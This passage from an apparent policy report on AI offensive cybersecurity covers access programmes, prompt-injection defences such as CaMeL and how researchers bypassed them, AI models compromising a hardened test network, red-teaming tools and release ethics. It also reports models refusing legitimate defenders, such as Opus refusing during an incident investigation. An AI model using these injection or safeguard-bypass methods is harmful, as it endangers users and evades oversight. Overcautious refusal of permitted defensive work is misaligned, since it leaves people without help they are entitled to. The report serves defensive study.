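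The danger to defenders without early access comes mainly after the early-access period ends. Until then, they face attackers who still have the older model, as they did before. Afterwards, attackers have the new model too, and a small organisation may lack the money or staff to use it. At the rates in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a defender still using Opus 4.6 needs 13.2 weeks, against 7.1 for an attacker with Mythos Preview, and ships first only about 16% of the time.

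Governments also influence who gets access. Anthropic reviews applicants for its least restricted level together with the US government, so an electricity company in another country needs a form of American approval to test its own grid with that level of access. Happe and colleagues say that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to more companies, and they worry about countries that must depend on American or Chinese models. American allies have had fairly good access so far. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI lists NATO, ENISA and agencies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine among Daybreak's users.

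A programme can admit more people by checking them less, but this also makes it easier for attackers to join. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby, used Daybreak Blue to find a severe one in two hours. It could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers issued a patch. He could not have joined Anthropic's stricter Red Team level, which accepts only organisations. But Justicz says he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, and a criminal with a stolen licence might be able to do the same.

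Both developers reduce this risk by monitoring what members do after they join. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their session data to look for misuse. This requirement may deter companies with confidential code, and Anthropic is working on a version that stores the data on the customer's own systems.

### When the model refuses a defender

Safeguards that stop attackers also stop some defenders. Axios reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. Fernholz reports that Justicz thinks OpenAI has recently made Daybreak Blue less useful for finding flaws. Fernholz also reports that professionals feel held back when attackers can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

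When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Opus refused to help, and the company had to use an open-weight model instead. An attacker trying to improve malicious code might send almost the same request as an investigator trying to understand it, so the model's developer needs to know who is asking.

Verification can supply that information, and Anthropic's Defense Access now explicitly covers the investigation of break-ins. But Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, which is too long for a company with an intruder in its network, so a security team has to apply before it needs the model. Smaller organisations are the least likely to have done so. A team can also prepare by installing an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody can refuse a request and confidential evidence doesn't have to leave the company.

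Attackers could also have used Hugging Face's workaround. Restricting a closed model denies them only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks, and it denies unapproved defenders the same capabilities. Once an open-weight model catches up, the restriction no longer hinders attackers, but it can still delay a defender who has no substitute ready.

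## Which defences do not require building an attacker?

An organisation that cannot get early access to a leading model can still protect itself without building an attack tool. It can write software in which whole classes of flaw rarely occur, install patches sooner, or use the findings of someone else who does the attacking. Zhuo and colleagues hold that defenders must build offensive agents, but that is true only if these other defences are not enough.

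### Memory-safe languages

The serious use-after-free in curl was a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. C and C++ mostly leave it to the programmer to avoid such errors. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks for most of them before the program can run and rejects code that fails.

Google has been writing more and more of its Android operating system in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, against an industry norm of about 70%. The number of these flaws has also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

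Google achieved this by writing much of Android's new code in Rust while leaving most of the old code alone. If a program gains ten flaws a month and loses a fifth of its existing ones each month, the total settles at about fifty. If seven of the ten new flaws are memory-safety flaws, as the industry norm suggests, and new code no longer adds that kind, the total settles at fifteen without anyone searching harder.

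Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if Google had missed five more, the density would still be over 800 times lower. People have also had many more years to find flaws in the older code, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. This makes the exact ratio doubtful but could hardly explain such a large gap.

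Google reports that using Rust speeds up development, whereas security measures usually slow it down. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google rolls back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the developers write both languages, so the difference is probably not just due to better programmers choosing Rust.

Rust does not protect against stolen passwords or default security keys like the one JadePuffer's agent tried. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, the kind Rust is designed to prevent.

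### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Developers can apply the same idea to prompt injection. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger a consequential action. A developer who follows this rule assumes that some attacks will fool the model and limits what they can achieve. Unlike adversarial training, this approach doesn't require a steady supply of new attacks.

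CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of some job applications. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL would handle such a request:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the applications. It writes a short program to fetch them, have them summarised and send the summary to Julie.
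2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the applications and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action it can apply rules, for example that private data may go only to people entitled to read it.

An applicant who hides an instruction to email everything to a stranger can spoil the summary but cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists.

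Several groups have tested how much protection this gives and what drawbacks it has. Peters-Gill and colleagues used five models in systems where agents delegate work to other agents. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated test cases.

| Test | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL | Usefulness |
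|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% | 0.2% | Completed tasks fall by 21.6 percentage points, measured on a separate benchmark |
| Xu and colleagues | 16.7% | 0.1% | Completed tasks fall from 59.4% to 24.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in every test, but made the agents much less useful. The loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Small models often cannot write the working program that CaMeL requires. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 68% of one small model's attempts produced no program that would run, and CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar increase with the larger GPT-4o, which needed about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens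 for a typical task.

These benchmarks cannot show how much protection CaMeL adds to a strong model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the test used stored attacks, and an adaptive attacker can do more than those show. In *The Devil is in the Context*, no attack from the selected older cases succeeded against any of the systems, and only the new cases exposed a weakness. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is its guarantee against attacks that nobody has written yet.

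Much of the lost usefulness comes from making agents plan before they read. An agent cannot plan for a request like "do whatever my accountant's email asks" without reading the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences cannot support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have even more trouble, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for ordinary office tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance.

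Filters that screen incoming text can preserve more usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the filter PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through and kept usefulness at 90%. The percentages suggest about forty cases, so CaMeL may have blocked only two more attacks. But a filter gives no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it, and some filters also greatly reduce usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the filter PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every stored attack but cut completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and 8.2% of attacks succeeded when an automated attacker wrote them.

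Xu and colleagues offer CapLite, a design that needs less compute and guarantees that the agent can send money or messages only to recipients the user named. Fixed rules decide which actions to allow, so a small model does not have to write its own security program. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an agent with no defence. However, the agent completed only 28.1% of tasks with CapLite. The guarantee also doesn't cover the text of a message, so an attacker could still put false information into an email to the right person.

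### Guarantees need testing too

A guarantee holds only under the conditions its designers had in mind, and an attacker will look for others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL that appears when one agent passes work to another. The first agent treats the text it fetched as untrusted data but then includes that text in its request to the second agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Although every agent in their example used CaMeL, an injected instruction still got private data sent to an outsider. They closed the gap by sending instructions and data separately, which stopped all the remaining attacks but reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

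Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker who cannot add a step to an agent's plan may still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

Both groups needed attacks to show that the weaknesses were real, so a developer should not rely on the design alone. But neither group needed a general-purpose attacker like GPT-Red. They worked out where the guarantee might fail and built attacks to test that point. Testing a narrow guarantee can require much less skill at attacking than testing a model's general resistance, because the researcher knows which claim to disprove.

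### Installing repairs sooner

Better designs help new software much sooner than old software. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist. Energy companies run systems that their makers never meant to connect to the internet, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, and older industrial systems may be impossible to patch.

Where a patch exists, installing it sooner protects users whether a defender's tool, an attacker or a volunteer found the flaw. Suppose users install a patch at a steady rate until everyone has it after *D* days, and attackers have a working exploit *e* days after its release. If *e* is less than *D*, the average machine is then exposed to attack for

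$$E=\frac{(D-e)^2}{2D}$$

days. If *e* is *D* or more, everyone has the patch before the attacks begin. The table starts with the assumptions in Landolt and colleagues' game, where installation takes nine weeks and an attacker with the newest model needs about 24 days to turn a patch into an exploit.

| Time until everyone has the patch | Average exposure if the exploit takes 24 days | Average exposure if it takes one day |
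|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 12 days | 31 days |
| 2 weeks | None | 6 days |
| 1 week | None | 2.6 days |

Faster attackers more than double the exposure of users who take nine weeks to install all their patches. Users who finish within a week are safer against the fast attacker than the slower users were against the slow one. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real users don't install patches at a steady rate and the last machines may never get them.

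Automation can speed up patching. AI can draft a patch, automatic tests can check that the program still works, and devices can install the update without asking their owners. But a faulty patch also reaches everyone sooner. A vendor can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small share of users first and watching for failures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to respond to vulnerabilities much faster than most do now. Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* warns of a large number of patches for problems that have built up over decades. In December 2026 the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also told them to remove unnecessary internet connections,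 protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, and take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. He said that none of this advice was new and that the tools for it already exist.

The centre's annual report suggests that such basic measures would deal with a large part of the problem. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service, according to IT Pro. Most intruders therefore came in through places defenders already know to protect, although basic precautions might not have stopped them.

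On an old system that nobody can patch, an attack tool could do little more than show the owner which machine to disconnect first.

### Letting a few attack for many

Government institutes and outside testers can attack a system on behalf of everyone who uses it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons for developers to invite them in: to discover new risks, test existing safeguards, draw on specialist knowledge and get an independent judgement. OpenAI can turn the testers' findings into automated tests and run them again on later models.

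OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's experts first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

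Mozilla often needs only a crash to justify a repair, but CAISI would have dismissed two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent if it had not built an attack. ChatGPT Agent's users benefited from that attack without receiving a copy of it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI let AISI see unreleased safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Ordinary attackers don't have these advantages, and most defenders couldn't get them either. OpenAI says that by the end of the testing, a successful attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. OpenAI is describing its own safeguards here, though it says AISI also thinks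 they improved.

AISI also tests what leading models can do to other people's systems. It worked with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed $50 and a little over five hours, presumably in its best run, and that AISI had expected the test to last for months.

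Experts had designed and reviewed this network, and AI models still found a route nobody had planned. That is good evidence that defenders need a capable attacker to test their designs. The models had help, though, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, no security staff were watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But an ordinary company can misconfigure a router too, and Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

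Other organisations can learn from the test without repeating it. Haigh based his December advice on the results, and a company can follow that advice without knowing how the models got in.

### What testers need from developers

This arrangement works only while developers give outside testers access, which OpenAI describes as voluntary. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI has since said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But defenders who rely on AISI's results cannot make a developer take part.

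Running dangerous tests in only a few places also concentrates the risk of accidents there. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident it reported in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. A few well-supervised testers still seem safer than thousands of companies each trying to contain its own offensive agent.

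### Sharing the results

Someone who builds an attack tool can share patches and detection rules without sharing the tool. Patches help everyone who installs them, and detection rules help even defenders who cannot change the software. The NCSC also shares warnings through its Early Warning service, which told 8,500 organisations in a year that intruders might already be in their systems, IT Pro reports.

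A developer can also share a model it has hardened with its own attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If customers use the model only through the developer's service, the developer can still watch for misuse. Releasing it for anyone to download would benefit more people, but attackers could then practise unmonitored on their own copies. Sharing the attacks themselves would help other developers train their models for a while.

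### Who needs to build?

Companies that train widely used AI models have the strongest case for building an automated attacker, because only they can retrain those models. Government institutes and specialist testing firms also need attack tools that keep up with the newest models, because other defenders rely on their judgement. A researcher who invents a new defence must test it against attacks, but can often create them by hand.

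Access is usually enough for companies that maintain their own software or build products on someone else's model. Mozilla built a pipeline around Anthropic's model without having to train it. Many tools for testing AI products already exist, and 18 of the 23 resources CSET reviewed can run tests directly. Some tools come with a fixed set of attacks, while others, such as AISI's Inspect, provide a framework in which a team writes its own tests. The team still has to choose a tool that fits the danger it is worried about, because a good score from the wrong tool could give it false confidence.

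Most hospitals, schools, small businesses and phone owners need only the results of attack tools, delivered as updates, warnings and safer products. They have nobody to run such a tool or fix what it finds, and automatic updates require no work from them. Volunteer software maintainers, such as curl's, also need results, but ones that have already been checked and come with tested patches.

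## How should an AI safety team decide what to build, demonstrate and release?

Most organisations need only the results of attack tools. An AI safety team is more likely to need its own tool, because it may be studying a new kind of attack or testing a defence that nobody has tried to break. It then has to decide how much of its work to share. Researchers face the same decision whenever they write a paper about an offensive agent, but few explain how they decided.

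### What researchers report now

Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers gives the best picture of current practice. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Because much of this research appears only as preprints, they added 19 more from the papers that cite two early and influential ones. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only generate exploits. Each of the 54 papers presents an agent that its authors ran against a real or simulated target.

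Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether its authors mentioned misuse and whether they released their code, and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers by the same rules, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment, such as isolation or human approval | 49 | 91% |
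| That someone could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Releasing the code | 21 | 39% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Weighing harms against benefits and stating a decision | 4 | 7% |
| That better models will make misuse more dangerous | 2 | 4% |

Concrete measures include reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, restricting access to the agent, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In four of the eight papers, the only concrete measure was withholding or restricting the tool.

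Happe and Cito emphasise the gap between the 57% who recognised the danger and the 15% who did something about it. The 27 papers whose authors released their code or printed the agent's offensive prompts are more telling. In 19 of them, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but in 15 of those 19 they offered no concrete measure against misuse.

The audit may make researchers look more careless than they are. It covers only what they wrote down, and 23 papers do not mention whether the code is available, so some researchers may have withheld it for safety. Happe and Cito also didn't count general advice, such as installing patches, as a concrete measure. Including it raises the share from 15% to 33%, and such advice is often right, since most of these agents use known attacks. Happe and Cito also work in the field they audited, and they wrote one of the two early papers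 from which they started.

The 4% figure is the most worrying for anyone considering a release. Nine papers mention that future models will change what the agent can do, but mostly as good news. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best safeguards of the day, which a later model then gets around. They argue that the maker deserves less blame if nobody could have foreseen this. But anyone who releases an agent today can foresee that its users will connect it to better models, even without knowing which safeguard will fail first.

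### What conferences require

Researchers need to publish, so conferences can influence what they do. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, required every paper for its August 2026 meeting to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to list everyone the research might affect, describe the possible harm to each, and state which harms they had reduced and which remained. They also had to give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it.

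USENIX warns authors not to make a decision and then look for an argument to support it. It doesn't accept that a procedure is ethical just because earlier researchers used it or an institutional review board approved it. These boards mainly protect study participants, and USENIX doesn't expect their members to know computer security well. It also tells authors and reviewers that sometimes the right choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

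Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors also face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, if they do not share the data and code behind a paper. The call for papers allows exceptions if authors explain them, and one example is an attack method that people could misuse before defences are in place. That example fits an exploit better than an offensive agent, because an exploit becomes less dangerous once users have the patch. A team that wants to withhold an agent permanently therefore needs a different justification.

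The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also required an ethics section, and its research ethics committee could recommend rejecting a paper. Authors had to report vulnerabilities by the deadline for answering reviewers, unless the chairs agreed to a delay. For 2027, the symposium asks authors who present new tools or modes of attack to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS 2026 requires an ethics appendix only if the work raises potential concerns, though the CCS paper template refers authors to the USENIX rules for guidance.

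Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. All six reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only USENIX required every author to describe measures against harm, and none required every author to discuss misuse. Happe and Cito expect many teams to satisfy the rules by writing about danger without reducing it. An agent that attacks an isolated laboratory network doesn't usually trigger an ethics review, and if it finds no new flaws, its makers have nothing to report to a vendor.

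Some evidence supports this concern. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 security researchers. They report that USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle of its 2025 conference, mainly because the ethics section was missing. Authors who overlooked this formal requirement may still have done careful work. Several interviewees feared that more rules would lead people to have an AI model write the section.

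In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX also tells authors to consider ethics as early as possible in the research. This matters for anyone building an offensive agent, because an ethics appendix written after the experiment cannot prevent an accident during it. USENIX lists an ethics committee with its own chair among the organisers of its 2027 symposium.

### Comparing a release with what attackers already have

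A team that wants to do more than satisfy a conference has to estimate how much harm its release would add. Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wrote about open-weight models, but the same steps work for an attack tool:

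1. Identify who might attack whom, and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, with existing tools.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was too incomplete to determine the marginal risk of open-weight models. Their comparison with existing tools is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, which also includes what attackers would soon discover themselves.

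The existing alternatives to a specialised offensive agent now include ordinary coding assistants. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing on the same set of practice challenges. Two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, were given only short instructions and scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised frameworks. Releasing an average framework therefore gives attackers little they couldn't get by giving a coding agent a short prompt.

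A better framework can still improve an agent's results. One called LuaN1aoAgent scored 83. Another, ARTEMIS, outscored OpenAI's own coding harness when both used the same model, and it avoided the refusals that stopped other agents. Comparing scores would not show the benefit of avoiding refusals if the testers had already found a way around them.

Peng and colleagues' results also suggest which parts of a tool matter most to an attacker. On a task that required exploiting a publicly known flaw, agents identified the flaw but failed to produce a working exploit in about 57% of attempts. Adding a library of security knowledge often made agents perform worse, because irrelevant entries misled them, but tested exploits for specific known flaws helped consistently. A team that wants to publish its agent could therefore reduce the risk by leaving out its working exploits. But these were practice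 challenges, and an attacker on a live network may need different help.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how marginal risk affects the decision. Suppose a team has a tool that finds flaws in other people's software and wants to compare the attacks the tool would prevent with those it would make possible.

$$\text{attacks averted} = F \times r \times e$$

The tool averts *F* × *r* × *e* attacks, where *F* is the number of flaws it finds, *r* is the share that defenders repair in time, and *e* is the share that attackers would otherwise have exploited. If the tool finds 200 flaws, defenders repair 60% in time and attackers would have exploited 5%, it averts 200 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 6 attacks.

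$$\text{attacks added} = A \times m \times s$$

Releasing a tool adds *A* × *m* × *s* successful attacks, where *A* is the number of attackers able to use it, *m* is the share of them who lacked the means without it, and *s* is the average number of successful attacks each of those would carry out. If 50 attackers could use the tool, 20% of them lacked the means without it, and each of those would carry out 0.5 successful attacks on average, release adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 attacks. A team that ignored marginal risk would count all 50 attackers and expect 25 additional attacks.

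If the team keeps the tool internal and there is a 5% chance that someone steals it and spreads it to the same attackers, the expected number of added attacks is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The table compares several possibilities.

| Decision and circumstances | Averted | Added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool internal | 6 | 0.25 | +5.75 |
| Release it; 20% of attackers lacked the means | 6 | 5 | +1 |
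| Release it; 50% lacked the means | 6 | 12.5 | −6.5 |
| Release it; other defenders raise the flaws found to 1,000; 20% lacked the means | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| The same, but defenders repair only 20% in time | 10 | 5 | +5 |

In the second row, release prevents more attacks than it adds, but the team would do better by keeping the tool. Release should be judged against the best alternative. With these figures, release becomes the better choice only if other defenders raise the number of flaws found by about 80%. If half the attackers lacked the means, those defenders would have to almost triple the number.

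In the last row, many defenders use the released tool and find five times as many flaws, but the software's maintainers cannot keep up, as happened at curl. Release is therefore slightly worse than keeping the tool internal in this case.

A published demonstration needs a separate estimate. If only one in five of the attackers who lacked the means could rebuild the tool from a paper, the paper would add one attack instead of five. The paper might also prompt other defenders to look for similar flaws, but they would first have to build or obtain a tool.

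### Which figures can a team find?

A team can count the flaws its tool finds and track how many the maintainers fix. It can sometimes survey other defenders to estimate how many would use the tool. The other figures are much harder to get.

Nobody knows how many able attackers there are or what share of them lack the means. Researchers could give one group of volunteers existing tools and another group the new one, then compare the results. This would measure how much the tool helps people of a given skill, but not how many criminals have that skill. Cases like the French-speaking attacker SOCRadar investigated show that some people depend on an agent, but we can't tell from them how common such people are.

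The share of flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited is just as uncertain. Kenna and Cyentia's 2% figure covers only flaws that were already public. Attackers might have found far fewer of the secret ones, or might now find more with AI. No one has a reliable figure for the chance of theft either, and that chance will differ between a large laboratory and a team of five.

The calculation also gives every attack equal weight. One worm like WannaCry does more damage than many small thefts, so a team whose tool could help someone build a worm shouldn't rely on the number of attacks.

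Given these gaps, the calculation is more useful for finding out which guesses affect the choice than for producing a total. Acting on a total built from one guess per figure would be a mistake. In the example, the decision depends heavily on how many attackers lacked the means and how many flaws defenders repair. The team can do little about the attackers, but it can help defenders repair more flaws by checking its findings and supplying tested patches.

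### From a published paper to an open tool

A team can choose between several kinds of release. Two well-known tools for testing AI models lie near the open end of the range.

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024. Its AI red team had started it in 2022 as a set of scripts for its own work. A tester connects PyRIT to an AI system and chooses a kind of harm. The tool then sends large numbers of hostile prompts, scores the replies and can use them to write the next prompt. Microsoft said that in one exercise on a Copilot product, the team generated and assessed several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks. It said it released the tool mainly to let other organisations find risks in their own AI systems and to share what its red team had learned. It also said that PyRIT does not replace manual testing.

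Anthropic released Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to investigate. One AI model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and simulating any software tools. Another model scores the conversations for problems such as deception or willingness to help with harmful requests. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. It argued that models can misbehave in far more ways than people can test by hand, and that no single organisation could do all the testing.

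The next table sets these tools beside other choices that makers have explained.

| What outsiders get | Example | Maker's main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The method and some examples | GPT-Red | To keep the skills trained into the attacker from adversaries |
| Test code, results and a few redacted records | *Baselines Before Architecture* | To avoid circulating a collection of exploits |
| Controlled use by selected defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | To let them find flaws before attackers have a similar model |
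| An open tool for testing AI models | PyRIT and Petri | To let many more people test AI systems |
| An open offensive agent | ARTEMIS | To give defenders an affordable tool and let researchers check the results |

Microsoft published PyRIT, its tool for attacking AI models, and OpenAI kept its own, GPT-Red, private. Both decisions are defensible. PyRIT organises attacks and relies on whatever model the user connects to it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red itself to attack, at great expense, so a copy would give an adversary skills that are hard to obtain elsewhere. A developer could reasonably publish the software that runs its tests and keep the trained attacker private.

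Releasing PyRIT or Petri is also easier to justify than releasing ARTEMIS. The developer of a closed model can notice thousands of hostile prompts, close the account sending them and improve the model for all its customers, whereas an organisation attacked by an offensive agent may never notice. But tools for testing models can still help attackers, since automation made published jailbreaks far more effective in tests by Lempinen and colleagues.

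Releasing a test can also make it less useful, even if no attacker copies it. If its scenarios end up in the training data of later models, those models may recognise them, and good scores will mean less. To avoid this, a team can publish the tool but keep some of its scenarios private.

Happe and colleagues want any team that releases an agent to publish a safety review with it. The review should explain which actions the agent's scaffold blocks, which it cannot reliably block because they depend on the model, and how someone might modify it. They also want makers to test an agent with at least two models, which helps show how much of its skill comes from the scaffold, the part the maker would release.

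### What the EU AI Act requires and exempts

The law leaves most of these choices to the team. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect those models against intruders. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. The article doesn't require these developers to automate their tests or publish the tools. A small team that tests someone else's model normally has no duty under the article.

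Happe and colleagues describe two research exemptions in the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research and testing before a system reaches the market. A team that builds an offensive agent and keeps it in the laboratory is therefore probably exempt.

It is less clear how the Act treats release. Happe and colleagues warn that publishing an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, and the Act could then apply if the agent is "high-risk". This will probably affect few teams, because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and a general penetration-testing agent does not clearly fall into it.

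The limits on demonstrations may matter more. The EU AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(8), doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a European team shouldn't assume that it covers a trial like the one Lin and colleagues ran on a live network. Happe and colleagues think the Act's ban on harmful manipulation restricts using AI agents to deceive people during red teaming. An employer-approved phishing exercise that harms nobody seems unlikely to fall under the ban, but a team planning one should get legal advice.

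Criminal law still applies to work that is exempt from the AI Act. This includes laws against breaking into computers and bans on attack tools, such as the one in Germany.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Researchers who attack a commercial AI model may break its terms of service, even if they intend to report what they find. The company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a company's promise to do neither as long as the researchers follow agreed rules.

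In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called for two such promises from developers. The first is not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws. The second is not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research, since a suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues didn't want companies alone to decide who counts as a researcher, because a company could favour people unlikely to embarrass it. They suggested leaving some of that choice to independent bodies such as universities.

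Governments can make similar promises. Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it does not bind state or foreign prosecutors.

Better protection for researchers might encourage them to report more. In nine of the papers Happe and Cito examined, researchers got around a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the model's developer. Many of the researchers probably thought the bypass too ordinary to report, but some may have worried about losing access. Happe and Cito want researchers and developers to agree on a standard way to disclose such bypasses that gives the developer time to respond before publication.

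A safe harbour binds only whoever grants it. If a developer permits a team to attack its model and the agent breaks into another company during the test, the permission does not protect the team from that company. USENIX also expects authors who break terms of service to have assessed the risks and concluded that breaking the terms was justified, whether or not the company would object.

### Questions to ask, in order

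A team can use the following questions to decide separately what to build, what to demonstrate and what to release. An unfavorable answer to an early question may make the later ones unnecessary.

Before building:

1. What will the team learn or repair with its own tool that it could not with an existing one? If access to a current model and an open testing framework would do, the team should use those.
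2. Who outside the project can refuse? The authors want a publication, so they shouldn't be the only judges. The team should name at least one person who understands attacks and gains nothing from the paper, and one who would have to deal with the consequences, such as a software maintainer or a security manager. They should review the plan before the work starts, and the team should agree in advance that they can stop the building, the demonstration or the release.
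3. Can the team contain the tool and watch it while it runs? If not, it should work on disconnected machines or hand the test to someone better equipped.
4. Who will repair what the tool finds, and how fast? The team should limit its search to what those people can handle.

Before demonstrating:

5. Who could the account harm? *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps researchers identify the people their work affects, and Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* relays a recommendation that company red teams do the same. The list should include people who use the vulnerable product without knowing it.
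6. Has everyone who can fix something had a warning and time to act? This includes the developer of any AI model whose safeguards the team got around.
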